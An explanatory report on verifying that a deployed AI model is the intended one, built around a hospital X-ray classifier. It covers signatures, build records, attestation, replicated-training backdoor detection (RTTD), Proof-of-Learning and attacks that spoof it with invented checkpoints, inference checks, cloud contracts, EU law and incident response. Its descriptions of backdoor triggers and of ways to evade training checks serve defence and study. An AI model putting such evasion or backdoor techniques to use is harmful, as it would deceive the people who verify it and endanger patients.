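Every new version of a model has a new digest, which users need to get from a source they trust. Signatures make this easier because users need to know only whose signature to expect. The publisher signs the digest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key approved that file.

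In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a tool for signing and verifying models. It works with models of any format or size, according to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025). OpenSSF says the tool accepts ordinary key pairs, self-signed certificates and Sigstore, a signing service that can link a signature to an online account.

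The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* takes the signer's expected identity as well as the model and the signature. Without an identity check, a program that accepts any valid signature would accept a backdoored model signed by a stranger.

A valid signature shows that a model is the one that was signed, which may not be the one its creators meant to sign. If an engineer picks the wrong checkpoint and signs it, every later signature check will pass, and the file will look more trustworthy than an unsigned one. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) therefore goes too far when it claims that signing confirms that a model is "exactly what was intended by its creators".

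A valid signature can also belong to an outdated model. If an engineer mistakenly restores last year's poisoned classifier, the server will accept it because its signature is still valid, unless the hospital has withdrawn that signature or the server also checks the version.

There is little evidence of how many people use model signing, and there seem to be no public figures for 2026 on how many models are signed or how many users check the signatures. OpenSSF credits contributors to its model signing project from companies including Google, NVIDIA, Intel, Meta, IBM and Microsoft. HiddenLayer, which helps lead the project, says in an undated post that NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting the standard.

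### Records of how a model was built

A build record can catch mistakes made before anyone signed the model. For the hospital's classifier, it would list the digests of the base weights, the X-rays and the software image, along with the training settings and every checkpoint the job resumed from. The provider can sign the record to make later changes detectable. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, another industry group, proposes working towards tamper-proof records about models. Meiklejohn (2025) argues in *Position* that publishers could use Sigstore to prove facts about their training data as well as to sign their models.

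The record is useful only if the software fills it in from the files it actually loaded. If a missing folder makes the job download a stranger's model, as in Checkmarx's demonstration, a record copied from the job request would still list the intended base weights. If the software instead recorded a digest computed from the downloaded file, someone could detect the substitution by comparing that digest with the hospital's order.

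Build records could also prevent the earlier accident in which two training runs shared a folder. Each checkpoint would carry the name of its run and the digest of the previous checkpoint. Before resuming, the training program would compare the name in the checkpoint with the name of its own run and stop if they differed. This check adds almost no overhead, and an honest provider has no reason to falsify the name.

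Even a complete record doesn't show that the ingredients were safe, since the digest of poisoned X-rays would match too.

### Asking the hardware

The checks so far don't show what a server has in memory. Some processors can provide an attestation, a signed statement of what software or model the machine has loaded. Typically, the hospital sends the server a random number, and the processor signs it together with digests of the running program and the model. The hospital then compares the digests with the ones it expects. The random number prevents the server from reusing an old statement.

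*OVIG* (2026), a paper on checking AI training, calls hardware attestation an important but incomplete safeguard. Attestation depends on the processor keeping the protected program separate from the rest of the machine, and researchers have found ways around that separation. An honest provider could catch an accidental replacement without attestation by logging the digest of each model its servers load. Attestation adds protection against a provider or an intruder who falsifies the log.

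An attestation also covers only one machine. When Anthropic's load balancer sent requests to the wrong servers, an attestation from one of the right servers would not have revealed the error. The hospital would need proof that the machine it checked was the one that examined the X-ray. And if the expected digest belongs to the wrong model, that model will pass the check.

### Why training is harder to check

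Nobody can compute the digest of the hospital's classifier before training, because the weights don't exist yet. If the job resumes from another run's checkpoint, the first digest will be taken from the wrong model.

The hospital could repeat the whole training job and compare the results, but this would double the cost, and two honest runs would probably produce different digests. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits:

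(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,010

In the first sum, each 4 disappears when the computer rounds. In the second, the 8 is just large enough to change the result. Real processors keep more digits, but they split long sums into parts and combine the parts in different orders. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists other causes, including differences in how processors handle very small numbers and generate random numbers. A "deterministic mode" in the training software makes a run repeatable on the same machine but doesn't guarantee the same result on a different model of processor.

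Anyone who checks training by repeating it must therefore either tolerate small differences or find a way to eliminate them.

### Proof-of-Learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, chose to tolerate the differences. The provider saves a checkpoint every k steps and records which training examples it used. A checker loads the checkpoint from step t, repeats the next k steps, and accepts the result if

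d(W, W′) < δ

Here W is the provider's next checkpoint, W′ is the checker's version, d measures the distance between them, and δ is the allowed difference. To save work, the checker can repeat only the stretches of training where the weights changed most. The method was partly meant for training spread across many machines, where a hardware failure could accidentally corrupt the results.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, describe an earlier attack that exploits the tolerance, δ. An attacker who already has the final weights invents a series of checkpoints so close together that each change is smaller than δ. The researchers found that this attack needed generous settings, such as 100 steps between checkpoints and a 10 per cent allowed difference, but they also developed attacks that needed less computation and worked with other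 settings. They concluded that nobody could prove such a check secure without a better theory of how training works.

These attacks matter less if the provider is honest. In the shared-folder accident, the job jumped from the hospital's step 7,000 to another run's step 20,000. Nobody would have invented checkpoints to hide the jump, and a checker who repeated training from step 7,000 would have got very different weights. Checking the largest changes first would probably have found the jump quickly.

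### Repeating training at several providers

*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, by Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), describes a method for customers who can't repeat the training themselves. They call it RTTD, for "Replicate Training To Detect". It works in four steps:

1. The customer divides training into short runs and sends them to a main provider one at a time, downloading the weights after each.
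2. For some randomly chosen runs, the customer sends the same starting weights, data and instructions to other providers as well.
3. The customer measures how differently each pair of returned models behaves.
4. A statistical test determines whether the main provider's model belongs with the honest ones.

Comparing the weights directly was risky because a malicious provider could train the backdoor more slowly to keep its weights close to the honest ones. The researchers mostly used a measure called Zest instead. It hides random parts of sample images and records how each model's answers change, which shows which parts each model relies on. The distance between two models is small if they rely on the same parts.

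The main experiments simulated 16 providers, eight of them malicious. Their models form 120 pairs, 28 of which contain two honest models. Honest models differ only by chance, so the distances between the models in these 28 pairs should be similar. RTTD looks for the tightest group of 28 distances, then tests whether enough of the main provider's distances fit that group.

#### What the experiments found

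RTTD assumes that some providers are honest, that the customer knows the minimum share of honest providers, and that the malicious ones don't cooperate or plant identical backdoors. The eight malicious providers used variants of five attacks. Some added visible patches to images, as in BadNets, while others warped the images slightly, reduced their colours or used a second model to design a nearly invisible trigger.

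Across 15 repetitions with different settings, RTTD classified 239 of 240 providers correctly and wrongly flagged one honest provider. Attackers who knew about the method tried to imitate an honest model's Zest results and failed. In a small test with a language model that sorts news articles, RTTD classified all five providers correctly.

Accuracy was lower at the very beginning of training, at 74.0 per cent, because honest models still differ a lot at that stage. Jia and colleagues consider this a minor weakness, since later training tends to erase a backdoor planted so early. High learning rates (large adjustments at each step) also made honest models harder to recognise.

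The standard test needs about six honest providers to exceed 95 per cent accuracy, however many there are in total. With five providers, a different statistical rule worked perfectly, but the researchers chose its threshold to fit their results. With three, the customer can send each provider the same job several times, but at least two of them must be honest.

#### What it costs

If m runs of k steps go to n providers instead of one, the extra training is

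m × k × (n − 1) steps

plus the cost of comparing the models. In one example, training consists of 45 runs of 2,000 steps. Repeating nine of them at four additional providers means 36 extra runs, or 80 per cent more training. If the main provider could plant a backdoor in a single step, the chance of checking the run that contained it would be 9 in 45, or 20 per cent. Most backdoors need more than one step, so the real chance should be higher.

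The hospital would also have to send its patients' X-rays to five companies, which increases the risk of a leak.

#### Would it catch an accident?

The experiments covered only deliberate attacks, but RTTD should also detect a provider that loads the wrong checkpoint during a repeated run. The provider would return a model that behaves differently from the others, whether or not that model has a backdoor.

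If the accident happens in a run that nobody repeats, later checks won't reveal it. The customer will download the wrong weights and send them to every provider as the starting point for the next run, and the honest providers' results will all match. In a similar experiment, where the starting model already had a backdoor, RTTD correctly judged that the honest providers had done nothing wrong, but the model was still unsafe.

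Honest providers can also make the same mistake independently. If the hospital sends them a base model's name instead of its file, and a stranger has taken over that name, they will all start from the stranger's weights. Their results will then agree, just as they would if the providers had colluded.

### Making repeated training match exactly

Donaghy and colleagues instead eliminated the numerical differences. They wrote software that adds numbers in the same order on every supported processor, and used it to train a language model with 1.6 billion weights. They published the training data, a digest for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary computer and compare the result bit for bit, so many volunteers could together check the whole run.

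On six machines, the training ran about five times slower than with well-optimised standard software. The method can expose a backdoor that came from undisclosed data, but it can't show whether the disclosed data contained poisoned documents.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reduces the work needed to check a training run by combining occasional repetition with a quick fingerprint of the weights at every step. The fingerprint after one step must match the fingerprint before the next. On a model with 2 billion weights, this increased training time by at most 19 per cent and memory use by at most 11 per cent. If the hospital's job loaded another run's checkpoint between two steps, the fingerprints should no longer match, and the mismatch could be detected without repeating any training.

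Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, designed a similar check for customers who have a provider fine-tune a language model. Before training, the two sides agree on a digest of the base weights. The provider then seals its records of every step before an auditor chooses which ones to repeat. If k of N steps are wrong and the auditor picks s at random, the chance of picking at least one wrong step is

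1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 200 steps and ten checks, this is 5 per cent for one wrong step, 23 per cent for five and 41 per cent for ten. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to find a single bad restart.

Xia and colleagues raised the chance of picking a bad step by checking more of the steps with unusual changes in the loss or the weights. In two tests with altered learning rates, this cut the median audit time by 49 and 67 per cent compared with random sampling, for the same target chance of picking a bad step. When the provider had skipped updates instead, the bad steps rarely looked unusual, and the audit took 38 per cent longer than with random sampling. Replacing the weights with those from another run would probably produce a very unusual change.

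### Checking the answers

The hospital can check a small classifier's answers by keeping its own copy and rerunning a sample of X-rays through it. In the earlier example, 0.8 per cent of X-rays went to a server with the wrong classifier. Rechecking 1,000 randomly chosen X-rays would leave about a 1 in 3,000 chance of missing that server.

Language models need a more elaborate version of this check because they take a lot of computation to run and are partly random. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's internal calculations. Once every 32 tokens, the server saves the 128 largest numbers from the last layer and compresses them into 258 bytes. It saves large numbers because rounding affects them less than small ones. A checker with the same model then processes the prompt and answer together, which is much faster than generating the answer one token at a time. It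 compares its own largest numbers with the saved ones, allowing for small differences.

TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision in its tests on three language models, with no false alarms. It also tolerated differences in processors and software. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) trained a language model of the same name with help from computers that its team didn't control, and used TOPLOC to check those computers' work. Checking took as little as a hundredth of the time needed to generate the text, and checking only a random sample could save more time.

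*DiFR* (2025) describes two checks that reduce the burden on the provider. In the first, the customer asks the service to choose the most likely token each time, then compares the answers with those of a trusted copy, allowing for numerical differences. This check needs only the text and adds no work for the provider. The second uses internal calculations, as TOPLOC does, but sends 25 to 75 per cent less data than earlier methods.

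*VeriLLM* (2025) reports that verifying an answer takes on average 0.78 per cent as long as generating it, although its breakdown of one request's total time gives 3.5 per cent. Checking less saves money, but in the same paper, reducing the sampling rate from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent raised the share of bad results that escaped detection from less than 0.01 per cent to 1.6 per cent.

Mathematical proofs can offer a stronger guarantee without revealing the weights, but they are far slower. Ong and colleagues report that zkLLM, one such system, takes 986 seconds to prove a single calculation by a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, with one calculation per token, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) sets the goal that anyone with an ordinary computer should be able to confirm that an answer came from the commercial model the provider had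 committed to, even though its weights are secret.

Customers can check more on their own if they have the model's weights. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security for hosted models, found only one suitable method that doesn't need the provider's help, the statistical comparison in *Model Equality Testing*. DiFR's text-only check appears to be another. Both need a trusted copy of the model to confirm which model is running.

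### Following one model through the checks

Suppose the provider's software computes a digest as soon as the hospital's training job ends, and the training team signs that digest. A conversion program then prepares the model for the server. The software computes a second digest, the team signs the converted file, and the registry stores both. Each server checks the digest when it loads the model. The hospital keeps a copy of the file from the end of training and uses it to recheck a sample of X-rays.

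Four things could go wrong:

- **Restart.** The training job crashes and resumes from another run's checkpoint.
- **Conversion.** The conversion program outputs a model left over from an earlier job.
- **Registry.** An engineer overwrites the stored file with last year's classifier, which has a valid signature.
- **Server.** The load balancer sends some of the hospital's X-rays to a server that correctly holds another customer's model.

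The table shows which checks would catch each error if it happened on its own.

| Check | Restart | Conversion | Registry | Server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digest | No | No | Yes | No |
| Signature | No | No | Only if it covers the version | No |
| Build record | Yes, if it lists the checkpoint loaded | No | Yes, if the server requires this run's record | No |
| Attestation | No | No | Yes | Yes, if it covers the server that answered |
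| Repeated training steps | Yes, if they include the restart | No | No | No |
| Rechecked X-rays | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a large enough sample |

Checking the digest doesn't catch the conversion error because everyone expects conversion to change the digest. The second digest and signature then belong to the leftover model. A simple remedy would be to repeat the conversion on another machine and compare the files. Unlike training, a plain change of format only rearranges the numbers, so the same program should produce the same file both times.

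Checking the digest doesn't reveal the server error, because the server has loaded the model it was supposed to load, and that model's digest and signature are correct for the other customer.

The restart error happens before the first digest exists, so the training team signs the wrong model, the servers load it, and the attestation matches. Rechecking X-rays doesn't help either, because the hospital's copy is also the wrong model. In the earlier timeline, the best moment to catch this error was 02:40, when the job was about to resume and the checkpoint it had found still carried the other run's name.

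## Who must prevent the error, and what should be done once it is found?

Cloud companies publish documents that divide security work between themselves and their customers. Microsoft's general rule is that whoever performs a task has to secure it. The hospital is therefore responsible if its own script fetches the wrong base weights, and the provider is responsible if its software resumes the training job from another run's checkpoint. The rule is sensible, but the contracts don't follow it, so it doesn't settle who pays for the harm.

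### Three ways to use the cloud

On a rented machine, the customer does most of the security work. Microsoft supplies the infrastructure and leaves customers to secure their own models, data and applications. AWS tells businesses that train a model from scratch, "You own every aspect of the model."

With a managed training service, the hospital supplies the X-rays and the settings, and the provider's software runs the job. Google Cloud is responsible for its infrastructure and for releasing new software images when it finds weaknesses in the old ones. Customers must control access to their data, monitor their own applications for incidents and make sure their jobs use the latest image. Neither party's listed duties include confirming that the delivered model is the one the job was meant to produce.

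The advice to use the latest image also conflicts with fetching by digest, because a job that always takes the newest image can't check it against a digest recorded earlier. The hospital would do better to update on purpose and record the new digest each time.

With a hosted model, the provider keeps the files and the customer only sends requests. According to AWS's *Data protection*, after a model's maker delivers its software to Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, AWS makes a "deep copy" in accounts that only the Bedrock team can open. This keeps customers' prompts away from the model's maker. But it also means that if AWS copied the wrong version, neither the maker nor the customer could find the error by inspecting the files.

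| | Rented machine | Managed training | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the model? | Customer | Customer, who usually also chooses the base weights | Customer, from the provider's list |
| Who controls the stored copy? | Customer | Customer, though the provider's software writes it | Provider |
| Who is most likely to substitute the wrong model? | Customer | Either | Provider |
| Who can inspect the files? | Customer | Customer, once the job has delivered them | Provider, and the customer only if the weights are public |

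### Who checks the models in a catalogue?

Microsoft offers more than 1,900 models in its Foundry catalogue and divides them into two groups. It hosts, sells and supports the first group itself, after what it describes as rigorous evaluation. Partners and the public supply the second, larger group, and typically validate those models themselves. Customers can download the files of open models, so they could at least compare digests with the original publisher's.

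In a separate post, Microsoft says it scans its "highest-visibility" models before release and marks them on their catalogue pages. It checks for malicious code, known weaknesses, signs of tampering in the model's layers, and backdoors. Its examples of backdoors, however, are code execution and network calls, which Microsoft itself distinguishes from backdoors in the weights. The company concedes that no scan catches everything and tells customers to rely above all on their own trust in the model's maker.

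Advice to use models from trusted makers and scan them for malicious code doesn't help much against an accident. A hospital may have good reason to trust a model's maker and still receive a different model because somebody at the cloud provider copied the wrong file. If the wrong model contains no malicious code, it would also pass the scan.

AWS accepts less responsibility for other companies' models. *Predefined models*, the documentation for an AWS sample project, says that AWS has no control over third-party models and that customers should assess them independently. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause that classes third-party models on Bedrock as "Third-Party Content", for which AWS's main customer agreement gives no warranty.

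### What does the law require?

The EU's AI Act places most duties for a high-risk system on its "provider", meaning whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under their own name. For the X-ray classifier, that would be the hospital, not the cloud company.

Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, the hospital would need measures against poisoned training data and tampering with pre-trained components. This covers somebody who plants a backdoor in the base weights. Article 15(4) better fits an engineer who picks up the wrong file by mistake, because it requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from their interaction with people or other systems. The Act therefore covers both the backdoor and the mistake,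 but in separate paragraphs and without mentioning the combination.

Article 25(4) requires a company that supplies tools, services or components for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. The hospital could use this agreement to require the cloud company to log the digest of every model its servers load. The duty doesn't extend to most free and open-source components, so the publisher of a free X-ray model usually wouldn't need such an agreement with the hospital.

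None of these duties applies yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need a safety assessment under other EU laws. The later date probably applies to medical software.

#### Reporting the mistake

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, covers cloud providers and many hospitals. It defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, so an accident can qualify. Companies have to report only significant incidents, and EU rules from 2024 set the thresholds for cloud providers. If a provider suspects a malicious act, it must report damage to the integrity of customers' data. Otherwise, it must report the damage only if it affects more than 5 per cent of the service's users in the EU, or more than a million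 of them, whichever is smaller.

One wrong classifier at one hospital would fall far below that. But an incident also counts as significant if it has caused, or could cause, a death or considerable damage to someone's health, and a classifier that misses pneumonia could do both. The provider would then have to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. It is less clear how the rules apply when someone accidentally installs a backdoored model, since the backdoor was malicious but the replacement was a mistake.

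The Cyber Resilience Act is less likely to apply because it excludes medical devices and generally leaves stand-alone cloud services to NIS2. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report severe security incidents and weaknesses that attackers are exploiting, so it would matter more to a company that sold security cameras with the wrong model inside.

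If patients' data leaks, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also applies. Its definition of a breach explicitly includes accidental disclosure. The cloud company must tell the hospital without undue delay, and the hospital must usually tell the data protection authority. If another customer receives the hospital's classifier by mistake, whether that counts as a breach may depend on how easily someone could extract patient information from its weights.

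### What does official guidance add?

Official guidance is more practical than the laws but isn't binding. *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), published by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI and co-signed by agencies from 18 other countries, recommends mapping every supplier, model and dataset that an AI system depends on. It also recommends checking the integrity of model files before loading them, which would catch some accidental replacements. But the supply-chain risk it describes is an attacker exploiting a supplier. Its section on human failures covers people trusting AI too much or using it without permission, but not loading the wrong model.

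*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, has the more useful definition of integrity, which is assurance that information and processing methods are accurate and complete. Under that definition, a swapped model is an integrity failure even if the engineer had permission to change the file. The report still separates accidents from attacks. Its chapter on unintentional factors covers bias, ethics, explainability, and software and hardware, while backdoors appear in the chapter on attacks.

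ETSI's separate baseline requirements for AI security come closest to a remedy. Under them, developers should publish digests of the model components they release, and operators should make sure they can restore a system to a known good state. The 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from NIST, the US standards agency, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, so it does not cover errors that involve no attacker.

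| Rule or guidance | Binding? | Does it address accidental replacement? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15(4) | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Indirectly, as an error or fault |
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Yes, from the same dates | No, only attacks |
| NIS2 | Yes, through national laws | Yes, if the incident is significant |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, for manufacturers | Rarely, because most cloud services fall outside it |
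| ETSI baseline requirements | No | Indirectly, through digests and recovery |
| NIST taxonomy | No | No, only attacks |
| ANSSI paper | No | Indirectly, through checks on model files |

None of them names the accidental installation of a backdoored model as a threat.

### What to do when somebody finds the wrong model

Suppose the provider discovers that the hospital has been using the wrong classifier for three weeks. Nobody knows yet whether it contains a backdoor.

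The hospital should stop using the model at once, since a search for the trigger could take days and still miss it. ANSSI recommends that organisations keep a way of working without AI, which here means having radiologists read the X-rays unaided. The provider also has to take every server with a cached copy of the model out of service.

Before replacing the wrong file, engineers should save it, its digest, the registry's history and the logs that show who or what put it there, because the quickest repair, copying the right file over it, destroys the best evidence. They should keep the saved copy where no script can deploy it, or the same accident could happen again. The hospital also needs the provider's help with the logs. According to AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock*, AWS handles incidents in the service itself and customers handle those on their own side, so each may hold only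 part of the record. The hospital should ask the provider early not to delete its part.

#### Restoring the right version

If the error happened after training, the hospital can restore the file whose digest matches the one recorded when training ended. If the training job resumed from another run's checkpoint, no correct final version exists, so the hospital has to resume training from the last checkpoint of its own run, which was step 7,000 in the earlier example.

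Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, told Microsoft's engineers to ask whether they could quarantine bad data, retrain the affected models and return to an earlier version. These questions were about poisoned data, but they also apply when a model is replaced by accident. An earlier version is unsafe to restore if someone withdrew it because of a fault, as the hospital did with last year's poisoned classifier.

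Engineers then need to find every model that came from the wrong one, including converted and compressed copies. The hospital may have fine-tuned it to detect tuberculosis, or used its answers as labels for training a smaller model. If build records list base weights by digest, engineers can search for the wrong model's digest to find the models fine-tuned directly from it, then search for those models' digests to find the next generation. Without such records, someone has to ask each team what it used. The provider should also check whether it used the faulty script for other customers.

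#### Reviewing three weeks of diagnoses

If the hospital processes 200 chest X-rays a day, the wrong classifier has labelled 4,200 in 21 days. The hospital can run all of them through the right classifier and have radiologists look first at those whose labels differ. If 5 per cent differ, the radiologists have 210 X-rays to look at first. The most urgent are those the wrong classifier labelled healthy and the right one labels pneumonia, because those patients may have gone home untreated.

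This review may also reveal a backdoor. The intended classifier was never trained to respond to the white square, so it should judge most marked X-rays normally, and those X-rays will be concentrated among the disagreements. If a radiologist notices that six of the 210 X-rays have the same square in the corner, the hospital has found the trigger and evidence that somebody used it. The method fails if both classifiers contain the same backdoor. For an agent, the review has to cover its answers, the commands it ran and the data it sent out.

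#### Passwords and notifications

Engineers should replace any password or key that the wrong model's files could have reached. If those files included code, engineers must do this without waiting for the review of the diagnoses, because a thief can use a stolen key immediately. They should rebuild the affected machines before installing new keys, or the same code may steal those too.

Finally, the hospital has to notify the patients whose diagnoses may have been wrong, and the authorities where the law requires it. If the backdoored model came from a public hub, the hospital should also tell the hub's operators, since other people may be downloading it.

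Customers may wait weeks to hear from a provider about an error. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2025) describes a fault in Vertex AI that sent some responses to the wrong recipients, although no model was replaced. The fault affected certain models from other companies and some that customers had deployed themselves on shared public endpoints. Google found it on 23 September 2025, finished the repairs five days later and published the bulletin on 21 October, four weeks after the discovery. The bulletin correctly told customers that they didn't need to do anything to prevent a recurrence, but a hospital in the same position would also want to know which past answers to recheck.

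#### Why restoring the model doesn't undo a leak

Restoring the right classifier corrects future diagnoses but doesn't affect copies of data that have already leaked. Unlike a stolen password, a leaked medical history can't be replaced. If code in the wrong model sent X-rays to an outside server, the X-rays are still there. If the hospital published a classifier with data traps in its weights, withdrawing it doesn't delete copies people have downloaded. A clinic that received the hospital's classifier by mistake can promise to delete it, but the hospital has no sure way to confirm that it did.

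### Who should pay?

Providers argue that customers choose their models, know what the models are for and are in the best position to test them. For example, a hospital can tell whether a diagnosis is correct when the cloud company can't. Microsoft tells customers to test any model as part of their complete system. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* includes Anthropic's terms, under which customers must not rely on factual claims in a model's answers without checking them independently. Providers could add that a customer who trains a model can easily keep its own copy and digest.

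Customers answer that they can't inspect the provider's systems. The hospital can test a hosted model's answers, but ordinary tests rarely reveal a backdoor, and the hospital can't see which file the server loaded. Securosis, a security research firm, argued in *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock* in June 2026 that shared responsibility, the division of duties between provider and customer, "fails customers in practice". The firm was objecting to data sharing with a model's maker rather than to wrong models, but customers don't control that part of the service either.

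The standard contracts favour the providers. In its customer agreement, AWS (2026) promises reasonable measures to help protect customers' content against "accidental or unlawful loss, access or disclosure". That list omits alteration, and a later clause disclaims any warranty that content will not be "lost or altered". Replacing a stored model with another is a form of alteration, so the promise does not cover it.

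The agreement also caps most claims at what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. If the hospital spent $30,000 on training, it could recover at most $30,000, however many patients the mistake harmed, unless the law forbids such a limit. If a patient sued AWS over the hospital's use of the service, the hospital would generally have to defend AWS and cover its losses, and the cap doesn't apply to that obligation. The service terms, which AWS (2026) updated in May, offer credits for periods when a service was unavailable, but these wouldn't apply to a server that promptly returns diagnoses from the wrong model, because it counts as available.

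Customers have the better argument when the error affects a hosted model or happens inside a managed training job, because only the provider can prevent it there. That changes if the error happens on rented machines, or if the hospital had the file and an expected digest but never compared them, and in those cases the providers have the better argument. This extends Microsoft's own rule for dividing tasks to the question of who pays.

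A large hospital may be able to negotiate terms closer to that rule. It could ask the provider to record the digest of each model it loads, keep the logs for a fixed period and report a wrong model within days. It could also ask for a higher liability cap for errors in steps that only the provider controls. The patient hasn't signed any of these contracts, but under a new EU directive on product liability, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a manufacturer can't use its contract with a customer to escape a claim from someone injured by its defective product.
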